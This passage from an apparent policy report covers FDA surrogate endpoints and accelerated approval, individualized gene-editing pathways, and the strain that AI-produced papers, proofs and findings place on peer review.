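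In CAST, the drugs had effects that the surrogate did not measure. A diagram in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) shows other ways a surrogate can fail. The surrogate may not be part of the process that causes the disease. Or the disease may have several causes, and the drug may affect only the one that the surrogate measures. A surrogate can also make a good drug look useless if the drug works through a process the surrogate does not measure.

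Doctors treating patients one at a time would have struggled to notice the harm. They could see the extra beats disappear, and when a patient died, the earlier heart attack was an obvious explanation. Showing that the drugs were responsible required a placebo group.

### How accelerated approval works

During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, patients were dying while researchers waited for enough deaths in trials to show whether a drug worked. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The drug should offer something that existing treatments do not, and the company must run a confirmatory trial. If that trial fails, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

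Surrogate endpoints with stronger evidence can support ordinary approval, which usually doesn't require a confirmatory trial afterward. Examples include viral load for HIV drugs and LDL cholesterol for drugs that prevent heart disease.

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half had become full approvals after a median of 3.2 years (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). A government inspector found in 2022 that 104 drugs still had unfinished confirmatory trials and that 35 of those drugs had missed their original trial completion dates. More than a year after approval, some companies had not settled on a trial plan or enrolled any patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*.

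Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw approvals through a faster procedure. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial generally counts as underway if it has a realistic completion date, has started enrolling patients and is making enough progress to finish on time.

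Starting the confirmatory trial early matters because patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor. A company can also use one randomized trial for both accelerated and regular approval, by reporting the surrogate endpoint first and following the same patients until it can measure survival. The FDA has encouraged this for cancer drugs.

The requirement to begin a confirmatory trial before approval is hardest on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Stealth had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling the priority review voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025, based on thigh muscle strength, and let the company begin enrollment afterwards.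 But RAPS reported that the agency has said it will not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible.

### What happened to the cancer drugs

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals. A study published in JAMA in 2024 followed the 46 that the FDA granted for cancer from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had become full approvals, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 remained unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%), according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). Fourteen of those 20 improved survival, according to RAPS (2024).

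The FDA gave full approval to nine cancer treatments without evidence that patients lived longer or better. It could do so because a confirmatory trial may also rely on a surrogate endpoint. Across the 48 conversions from accelerated to full approval from 2013 to 2023, the FDA relied on survival in 40% of cases, on the time before the cancer grew in 44%, and on tumor shrinkage in 14%, sometimes along with how long the shrinkage lasted.

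Some of the other 26 treatments may still have helped patients. Seven had unfinished trials, and some of the finished trials may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect on survival. But no trial had shown that any of the 26 helped people live longer or better.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 approved uses from 2012 to 2020 in Medicare, the American insurance program for older people. The study counted the patients who received each drug before the FDA confirmed or withdrew its approval, then used trial results to estimate how much longer those patients lived because they got it early.

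| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patients with early access | 178,708 |
| Life-years gained | 76,164 |
| Share of the gain from three of the 90 uses | 68% |
| Patients on drugs for uses with no survival benefit | 48% |
| Patients on drugs for uses later withdrawn | 17% |
| Extra cost to Medicare | $20.1 billion |

The average gain was about five months of life per patient, but few patients gained close to that amount. In the model, 41 of the 90 uses added no time to patients' lives, and four shortened them. The largest gains came from immunotherapy for melanoma and lung cancer. The main estimate assumed that a drug added no life if no survival data existed, so it may be somewhat low.

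Medicare paid about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. Breast cancer drugs that did not extend life spent an average of 36 months awaiting a final decision, compared with 16 months for those that did, so most patients with early access received the less useful drugs.

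The FDA has become quicker to correct mistakes. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that it withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. Most companies give up an approval when the agency asks. According to IntuitionLabs, the cancer drug Tazverik lost both of its approved uses in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial raised a safety concern.

The FDA also relies on surrogates for regular approvals. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most FDA approvals of drugs for adult cancers over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. Companies generally don't have to run confirmatory trials for these, so patients may never learn whether the drugs extend life.

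### Makena and aducanumab

Makena, a hormone injection for women at risk of giving birth too early, shows how long a correction can take. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, a surrogate for the babies' health. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found that 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and that the babies were no healthier.

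The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the company appealed and the drug stayed on sale for 30 months, until April 2023. Only two other companies have contested a withdrawal. The cancer drug Avastin lost its breast cancer approval after 11 months, and the myeloma drug Pepaxto was off the market after seven months under the faster procedure.

Withdrawal is also slow when the evidence is less clear. The liver drug Ocaliva failed its confirmatory trials, and the FDA refused it full approval in 2024. But in ordinary medical records, patients taking it appeared to do better than untreated patients, so the agency left it on the market while it considered more data. The company withdrew the drug in 2025, at the FDA's request, after more safety problems emerged.

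People disagreed about whether the FDA should have used accelerated approval for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers voted against approval. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, based on a surrogate endpoint, the drug's clearance of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

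Three advisers resigned over the approval of Biogen's drug aducanumab. Critics argued that a surrogate is meant to stand in for an outcome that hasn't been measured yet, but Biogen had already measured the outcome twice, with conflicting results. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare restricted coverage of amyloid-clearing drugs because they might not help patients. The company had until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, but it stopped the trial and gave up the drug in 2024, so it is still unknown whether aducanumab worked.

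Amyloid had some value as a surrogate. Lecanemab, a similar antibody, also cleared amyloid, and in an 18-month confirmatory trial it slowed decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference that small. Still, lecanemab went from accelerated to full approval in six months because its confirmatory trial had finished before the FDA first approved it.

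### Years saved and proof postponed

The case for surrogates is strongest when the real outcome is slow or rare. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that measures relapse or death can therefore finish in roughly half the time, and its result is fairly trustworthy because the R² for this disease is high.

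Surrogate endpoints can also make trials much smaller. In the earlier example, 200 patients were usually enough to show that a drug raised recovery from 30% to 50%. A trial with similar power would need about 4,000 patients to show that a drug cut deaths from 10% to 7.5%. With a surrogate that responds as clearly as recovery did, hospitals could test 20 drugs with the patients they now need for one. None of the changes to trial design in the previous section reduces the number of patients needed by nearly as much.

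These savings come partly from postponing the work of establishing whether the drug helps. The FDA granted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer from January 2013 to July 2023, or about 12 a year, and recent ones have taken about 3.6 years to reach full approval or withdrawal. Multiplying the annual rate by that time, as Little's law prescribes, gives around 44 cancer approvals awaiting confirmation at any time. If AI tripled the number of approvals each year and confirmation took just as long, more than 130 would be waiting. Each would need a confirmatory trial, and these trials would compete with trials of new candidates for the same patients.

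Companies have weak incentives to complete confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. A drug usually sells at the same price before and after confirmation, so a positive result adds little revenue, while a negative one may end sales. A company that earns $500 million a year from a drug that does not work keeps earning that amount for each year the result is delayed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* analyzed 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA later made full. Those with a proven survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to become full approvals, and the others took 3.7. The difference is consistent with these incentives, but a large benefit also shows up sooner in a well-run trial.

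Evidence from Medicare suggests that accelerated approval has been worthwhile for cancer as a whole, at least in years of life gained, because a few excellent drugs reached patients early. But the FDA could probably have kept most of that gain with fewer approvals. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed said that the larger a drug's effect on the surrogate, the more likely its benefit was to be confirmed. They also warned against using accelerated approval to rescue a drug that had failed to earn ordinary approval.

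### When AI designs drugs to move the surrogate

All these validation methods rely on data from existing drugs. A company that uses AI to search for the candidates that move the surrogate most may find some that move it in ways the older drugs did not.

Suppose nearly all candidates improve a blood test by 0 to 5 points and improve patients' health in proportion. One candidate in 1,000 improves the test by 10 points through some side route and does nothing for health. Statisticians who validate the test on 20 existing drugs have a 98% chance of seeing none of these, in which case they will find a perfect correlation. A company that picks the top scorer from a large number of candidates will get a different result:

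| Candidates searched | Chance that the top scorer does nothing for patients |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The test and the candidates are the same in every row. A longer search is more likely to find one of the rare exceptions, which is then certain to be selected because it has the highest score. Imperfect laboratory tests have the same weakness, but a failed surrogate does more damage because it can lead regulators to let the drug onto the market.

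A drug can change a surrogate endpoint without changing the condition it is meant to measure. For example, doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Cobicistat, which many people with HIV take to boost their other drugs, raises creatinine by blocking one of the ways the kidneys remove it, but doesn't affect how well they filter blood. A drug with the opposite effect on creatinine would appear to improve kidney function without doing so.

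Even without AI, companies have designed drugs around a surrogate. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, make a shortened version, typically at 10% to 50% of the normal level. Sarepta designed drugs that make Duchenne patients produce a shortened dystrophin too. Key FDA staff thought reaching at least 10% of the normal level would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The first drug, Exondys 51, raised dystrophin to less than 1% of the normal level, and the FDA approved it in 2016 despite sharp disagreement among its staff.

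The confirmatory trials have gone badly. In November 2025 Sarepta published results for two drugs similar to Exondys 51, and after 96 weeks patients taking them did not climb stairs significantly better than those on placebo. Its gene therapy, Elevidys, also missed its main goal. Patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 on placebo. The FDA still gave it full approval for children who can walk, partly because some secondary measures had improved. These results don't prove that dystrophin is a bad surrogate, since Exondys 51 barely raised it. But the correlation came from people born with the shortened protein, so it is weak evidence about boys who start making it after their muscles are already damaged.

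Trials have shown that a drug can improve a surrogate and still kill patients, as in CAST, and that a surrogate can lose much of its predictive power when treatment changes, as in colorectal cancer. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may not work for a drug with a new mechanism. No trial has shown that AI-designed drugs fail in this way more often than others, so that remains an inference.

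The problem may be modest at first, because most AI design today aims for candidates that bind to a target, and no company can try 10,000 candidates in patients and keep the one with the best surrogate result. Companies can select strongly for the surrogate only when an inexpensive laboratory test or computer model can predict it, but researchers are already building such models.

A surrogate's reliability also depends heavily on how many ways a drug can change it without treating the disease. For decades, HIV researchers have screened compounds for whether they stop the virus from multiplying in cells. This is close to optimizing for viral load, yet viral load has remained a reliable surrogate, because it is hard to lower the amount of virus throughout the body for years without treating the infection. A blood protein that rises as a disease gets worse is a riskier target, because a drug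 could block its production, speed up its removal or interfere with the test.

Companies could guard against this by keeping a second measurement out of the design process and checking it in the trial. If a drug slows a kidney disease, for example, both creatinine and a different marker of filtration should improve. The FDA could ask for more evidence when a drug moves the surrogate in a new way. In its 2026 draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness, the agency already prefers clinical endpoints where they are feasible. It also warns that the usual 2.5% error rate may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). A stricter threshold would screen out results due to chance, but not a drug that reliably moves the surrogate and does nothing else.

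Statisticians could determine whether a surrogate still works for AI-designed drugs by calculating a separate trial-level R² for them. The analyses of cancer surrogates each used 8 to 22 trials that had measured the final outcome. No single disease is close to having that many trials of AI-designed drugs, so for now the FDA can find out only by making each company finish its confirmatory trial.

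## Approving a process instead of each product

Shared control groups and surrogate endpoints make trials smaller or shorter, but every new drug still needs at least one trial. A regulator can sometimes avoid requiring a trial for each product by thoroughly examining a method of making therapies once, then testing each product made that way only lightly. Regulators have handled influenza vaccines this way for decades.

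### The yearly flu vaccine

Flu viruses change so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine most years. In February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter. The FDA chooses the strains for American vaccines soon afterwards, and companies then have about six months to produce the doses. A trial testing whether the new version prevents illness would finish after the season was over.

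The FDA treats new flu strains as a change to a vaccine it has already licensed. The company keeps its method of growing and purifying the virus, and the dose usually stays the same. Laboratories still check that the vaccine contains the right strains in the right amounts and that it is pure and sterile. European regulators also used to require a yearly trial in about 100 people, but they dropped it in the mid-2010s because the results were of little use.

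These checks ensure a consistent product, but the benefit still varies. In the United States, vaccination cut the risk of seeing a doctor for flu by about 60% in the 2010–11 season and by only 19% in 2014–15, when the most common virus no longer matched the vaccine.

An update can also bring a new harm. European regulators first approved Pandemrix, a vaccine for use in a pandemic, based on trials with a bird flu strain. In 2009 they let its maker switch to the swine flu strain then spreading. In Finland, the vaccine caused narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in about 1 in 16,000 vaccinated children and teenagers. A new trial would probably have missed this, because even with 5,000 vaccinated children there would have been a 73% chance of no cases.

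### A gene editor for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe shortage of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps remove ammonia from the body. Ammonia can damage the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form of the disease die in early infancy.

Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of Children's Hospital of Philadelphia led a team that made a treatment for KJ's mutation. The treatment used a base editor, which changes a single letter of DNA. A short sequence called a guide RNA directs the editor to the right place, and tiny fatty particles carry the treatment into the liver. The team also looked for unwanted changes elsewhere in KJ's genome and finished these tests within six months, according to slides that Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas prepared for the European Medicines Agency.

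The FDA took a week to allow the treatment. KJ received the first dose in February 2025 and had received three by April, with no serious side effects, according to Penn Medicine. He could eat more protein, needed less medication and recovered from ordinary childhood infections without ammonia building up. In February 2026, his doctors marked one year since his first dose, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP).

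The treatment probably helped, because this disease rarely improves so much on its own. But KJ was one patient, with no control group. His doctors also could not directly measure how many cells they had corrected, because they considered a liver biopsy too risky. He still needed some medication after treatment and will need monitoring for the rest of his life.

### The plausible mechanism pathway

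In November 2025 Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments like KJ's. Critics said the proposal lacked detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*. The agency published draft guidance on February 23, 2026, though the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) found that significant questions remained. The draft, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), covers severe diseases with so few patients that a randomized trial is usually impractical. It has five conditions:

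1. **A known cause.** The company must identify a specific abnormality and show that it causes the disease. In KJ's case, this was a mutation in the CPS1 gene.
2. **A treatment aimed at that cause.** The therapy should act on the abnormality itself or on a closely connected process. KJ's editor corrected the mutation.
3. **A well-understood course without treatment.** Researchers need good records of untreated patients, because these may take the place of a control group.
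4. **Proof that the treatment reached its target.** Doctors should confirm the edit, or measure something that depends directly on it. Without a biopsy, the evidence in KJ's case was indirect.
5. **Improvement in patients.** Patients must do better, or decline more slowly, than the disease's natural course would explain. An edit with no effect on the disease would not be enough.

The legal standard for approval is the same as for other drugs. The FDA expects companies to meet it with one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, which could include laboratory proof that the editor works. Because the first study in people may also be the pivotal one, companies should choose their outcome measures in advance and start recording each patient's condition before treatment. A surrogate endpoint can support accelerated approval.

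### One license for many versions

The February draft also allows a company to add versions for mutations it never tested in patients. The company would have to show in the laboratory that each new version edits the right place and check for edits elsewhere. FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), another draft, proposed more detailed rules in October, with comments due by November 27.

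Under the October draft, a company would define an "individualized feature space", the set of features that may vary between versions. For example, the guide RNA might change while the delivery particle, formulation and dose strength stay fixed. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains that the FDA would treat a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change, much as it treats a new strain in the flu vaccine. All versions would have to treat a disease caused by known mutations in a single gene and aim for the same editing outcome. The company would need the agency's approval before widening the limits, and a fundamental change could require a new license.

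*The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026), from Nexithon Technologies' investment blog, states that the versions tested in patients should represent the whole permitted range. It also reports that Beam Therapeutics, a gene-editing company, expects each later version to need about 10% of a full development package. If so, ten versions would take about as much work as 1.9 full packages instead of ten. The number of trial patients would fall even further, because the later versions would need no trials of their own.

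That 10% is a company's forecast. By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not cleared any new version through this route. Beam plans to start treating patients in early 2027 in a trial for phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which the body can't break down part of the protein in food. The company has chosen three editors for different mutations. In October, its competitor Prime Medicine treated the first patient with an editor for one mutation that causes Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. Prime does not expect its first results until 2027. It could reuse most of the editor's components for other mutations.

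### The platform technology designation

In 2022, Congress created a separate route that lets a company ask the FDA to designate a technology used in an approved drug as a "platform technology." Early evidence must suggest that other drugs could use the technology without becoming less safe or harder to make well, and that sharing it would make development or review significantly more efficient. With the designation, the company can reuse some of its earlier data and get more advice from the agency, but it must still show that each new drug works. Companies can use the October rules without this designation, and those that have it must still follow them.

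Sarepta, the maker of the Duchenne gene therapy Elevidys, received the designation in June 2025 for the virus that carries its therapies into cells. The FDA revoked it the following month, after three patients had died of liver failure. Two had been treated with Elevidys and the third with an experimental Sarepta therapy delivered by the same virus. The two therapies carried different genes, but any danger from the virus could affect patients receiving either one.

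### When the products are alike enough

A regulator can rely on earlier results only if the new product is like the tested ones in every respect that matters for safety and effect, or if a cheap test can detect any important difference. If a company tests ten randomly chosen versions and all of them work, up to 26% of the remaining versions could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), so the regulator also needs a good test for each new version.

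| Change | What stays the same | What a laboratory can check | What may appear only in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guide RNA in the same editor | Editor, delivery particle and target organ | Edits at the intended site and elsewhere | Rare or delayed harm |
| New antibody from the same design model | Basic structure and often the production method | Binding, purity and stability | Immune reactions and the effect of acting on the target |
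| New small molecule from the same generator | The software | Binding, solubility and some kinds of toxicity | Many side effects and whether the drug works |

Changing the guide comes closest to meeting the condition. With a new guide, the editor may act at the wrong place in the DNA or change letters next to its target, but researchers can check for both errors by sequencing edited human cells. The FDA issued separate draft guidance on these tests in April 2026. The tests may still miss very rare edits, and an edit that causes cancer might take years to do so. The effect on patients should be similar if each version restores the same gene to normal in the same organ, although patients whose mutations cause milder disease have less to gain.

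A new antibody is harder to judge because its effect depends on what it binds to. In 2006, six healthy men in London became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated doses hundreds of times higher. Most antibodies don't cause such a reaction, so the safety record of other antibodies would have been little help in predicting it.

Even antibodies with the same target can behave differently. Pfizer's bococizumab, like two successful drugs before it, blocked PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol. But about half of patients developed antibodies against the drug, which weakened its effect in many of them, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2016. A model that designs good PCSK9 antibodies could also produce one with this fault. Regulators might reasonably accept less new evidence about manufacturing, but they would still need a trial.

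Small molecules from the same generator may have nothing in common except the software. Even closely related drugs can differ in safety. Cerivastatin acted on the same enzyme as the cholesterol-lowering statins already in use, but it caused fatal muscle breakdown far more often, and its maker withdrew it in 2001. A general-purpose generator can propose molecules that differ much more than statins do, for targets that no drug has ever acted on.

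### Why this does not extend to approving a generator

In the gene-editing case, the FDA would approve a family of physical products with fixed parts and a narrow range of permitted changes. It would not need to approve how a scientist or an AI system chooses a guide, because the laboratory tests examine the guide itself. The molecules from a general-purpose generator share no such fixed parts, and no laboratory test can show whether an arbitrary molecule will help patients.

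A regulator could in principle trust a generator because of its track record, but to be 95% confident that at least 90% of the generator's drugs work, the regulator would need to see 29 successes in a row. No generator is close to that yet. The record would also apply only to the version of the software that produced it and to similar diseases and targets. Even then, up to one drug in ten might not work, and the regulator could not tell from the record which ones.

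A good record could still justify a smaller trial, since it raises the chance that a candidate works before anyone tests it.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to the plausible mechanism pathway is the lack of a randomized control group. Patients may improve because of better care or because their disease fluctuates, and doctors often try a new treatment when patients are at their worst, which makes some recovery likely anyway. The FDA replies that a dramatic improvement soon after treatment can be convincing without a control group if patients almost never improve that way on their own.

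Whether three patients improving in a row is enough evidence depends on the disease. If 5% of untreated patients would improve as much as the treated patients did, the chance of three in a row without an effective treatment is 1 in 8,000. If 40% would, the chance is 6.4%, and it would take five in a row to get below the usual 2.5% threshold. The pathway is therefore best suited to treatments with large effects on diseases that rarely improve on their own.

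When therapies are easy to design, selective reporting is a problem even in those diseases. If doctors gave 100 useless treatments to one patient each, and each patient had a 5% chance of improving anyway, about five would improve, and those cases would be the most likely to be published. A registry that enrolled every patient before treatment would reveal the other 95. It could also detect delayed harm if doctors kept following the patients. The FDA encourages companies to share data and expects to require more safety data after approval, but its February draft does not require a registry of this kind.

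Supporters also point out that a child with a unique mutation often has no other treatment. A conventional trial of a drug for that mutation is impossible, so requiring one would mean offering the child nothing. This argument is strong in KJ's case but weaker for phenylketonuria, which many patients can control with a strict diet or existing drugs. Beam's three editors could also suit up to half of American patients with the disease. Researchers could combine patients with different mutations in one randomized trial, and the FDA says it is open to platform trials of this kind.

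Companies also have a financial incentive to claim that a new product resembles an old one. Industry groups have asked the FDA to extend its draft guidance on reusing earlier gene-editing data to other cell and gene therapies, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance*. The draft provides some protection because companies must explain scientifically why the earlier data apply to their product, and they get no blanket exemption from producing new data (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

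A shared license also gives companies a reason to be careful, because a serious fault in one version could stop sales of all of them. But once a fault appears, the company will want to argue that the other versions are different. The FDA could limit such arguments by requiring companies to state in advance which faults would count against every version.

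## How AI-produced scientific claims are checked and rationed

Publishing a scientific claim doesn't require permission, as selling a drug does from the FDA, and the checks on it are weaker. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor asks a few experts, called reviewers or referees, to check it, usually without pay. Preprint servers post papers before this peer review. On arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer moderators check only whether a paper is suitable to post. AI-produced scientific claims, meaning results, proofs or hypotheses that an AI system generated wholly or largely, join the same queues as everyone else's work.

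### More papers for the same reviewers

Publishers and arXiv report rapid growth. The first three rows below come from *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of peer review, and the last comes from *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026).

| Where and when | Papers submitted | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
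| Elsevier journals, 2025 | Over 4.2 million | About 20% |
| Springer Nature journals, 2025 | 3.1 million | Over 30% |
| arXiv, 2025 | 284,486 | 14.3% |
| arXiv, January to August 2026 | 230,322 | 26.8% |

For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over roughly the same period, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

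Some of this growth has nothing to do with AI, so Nee and colleagues compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other arXiv fields that had tracked it closely until the end of 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematics had 11.9% more entries than expected from the mix. The share of mathematics authors with at least five papers in those months rose from 2.45% to 3.80% in a year. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, since AI had recently become much better at proofs, but the comparison can't rule out other causes.

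Reviewers have not kept up with requests. In one large submission system, experts accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to industry data that Achim cites. Invitations more than doubled over that period, so the number of acceptances barely changed. The trend is older than AI. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

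*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines AI's effect on output using 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. A detector judged from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it, and the researchers treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of their AI use. From then on, adopters produced 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science) than similar authors with no flagged papers.

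Dating an author's adoption of AI by their first flagged paper can create an apparent increase in output where none exists. An author who posts four papers in a month has four chances of being flagged, so the first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The preceding month has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) repeated the analysis in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* using flags unrelated to AI, including random ones, and found a similar rise each time.

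In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the original team accepted that the problem was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. They identified AI users from 2023 papers and found that those users' output was 17% or 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the same months of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. A more cautious comparison, in which some of the control authors adopted AI later, gave about 7%. AI users probably became more productive, but by less than the original figures suggest. None of these estimates shows that AI was the cause, because ambitious authors may also be quicker to adopt it. The estimates are also based on the use of models that are now more than two years old.

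The study's other main finding matters more for reviewers, and the dispute does not affect it. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex writing used to be weak evidence of careful work, and editors who still rely on it may now be picking the wrong papers.

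### What it costs to check a claim

Some AI-produced claims are easy to check even if they were hard to find. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It was in a form that a computer could check line by line, so nobody had to search thousands of steps for a mistake.

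A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to decide whether the definitions mean what they should. If the formal definition of quantum Yang-Mills theory had omitted the requirement that particles interact, a much simpler theory would have satisfied it, and the checker would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof and accepted it in November. The committee also said in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, which proof checkers do not assess.

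Attacks on codes are also easy to test. If someone claims to have recovered a secret key, anyone can try it. If a full attack would take too much computing power, researchers can run it against shorter keys and measure how the computing power needed grows with key length. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The claim that HAWK was secure had been far harder to check, and experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding this weakness.

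Checking a biological finding usually requires laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted for editing genes. Other researchers can quickly check that the DNA sequences exist, but to learn what the enzymes do, someone has to produce them, put them in cells and run experiments. In early October their function was still unknown. The system's novelty was also in dispute, because a former Copenhagen researcher told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there.

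A therapy is the most expensive claim to check, since it takes patients and years of follow-up.

Most papers contain neither a formal proof nor a test that anyone can run, so an expert has to read the argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. AI can now do part of this work. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. They told a Google model to review the preprint, check its own review for invented faults, and then revise the review. The model found a fatal flaw that the paper's first human readers had missed. The paper defined one property as holding perfectly, but the property held only with high probability in the system the paper built.

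An expert can fairly quickly confirm a specific flaw that a model has pointed out. When a model finds nothing wrong, the expert learns much less, because the model may have missed something. AI review is therefore more useful for rejecting papers than for certifying them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, made sensible use of this asymmetry for its 2026 meeting. Its *LLM feedback* program let authors opt in to an automated review so that they could deal with any faults themselves.

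### Why cheaper papers could mean less knowledge

More papers strain reviewers. Achim argues that making papers easier to produce can also reduce the amount of verified knowledge, even if the number of researchers stays the same, because editors lose information they use.

The model includes researchers, an editor and volunteer reviewers. Researchers know the quality of their work and choose its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive to make a paper. The editor can see a paper's scope but not its quality, and decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers give more time when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge. The editor tries to use that time to maximize what Achim calls "verified value", the expected scientific contribution that review establishes.

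Scope is informative because it is costly to produce. The editor can reserve the most valuable treatment for ambitious papers as long as weaker researchers don't find it worthwhile to imitate them, which requires

extra value of the treatment to a weak researcher ≤ extra cost of producing the larger paper

Suppose a weak researcher would work up to 10 extra days to get the treatment, but the larger paper takes 12 extra days to produce. The weak researcher won't produce it. If AI cuts the 12 days to 4, imitating stronger researchers becomes worthwhile.

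The editor can respond by demanding still larger papers. In this example, the extra scope would have to be two and a half times as great to take 10 days again, and reviewers would have to read all of it. The editor can also treat strong and weak papers more alike, by examining strong work less deeply than it deserves and weak work more deeply. Both responses use reviewers' time badly. Achim proves that, once papers are easy enough to produce, making them easier still can never raise the amount of knowledge the editor gets from a given number of reviewer hours. The amount falls as long as keeping strong and weak papers apart wastes reviewers' time, and stops falling if the editor no longer tries to separate them and treats all papers the same.

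Reviewers then notice that each hour of their time achieves less, so they offer fewer hours. The size of this effect depends on how much verified knowledge increases with reviewer time. If 1% more time yields 0.5% more knowledge, and the difficulty of sparing another hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, a 3% loss of verified knowledge grows to 4%.

In this model, easier production can reduce verified knowledge because the editor loses a signal of quality. If the editor could see quality directly, this would never happen. Science might still benefit overall, because researchers save the effort they used to spend on writing.

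The result depends on several assumptions:

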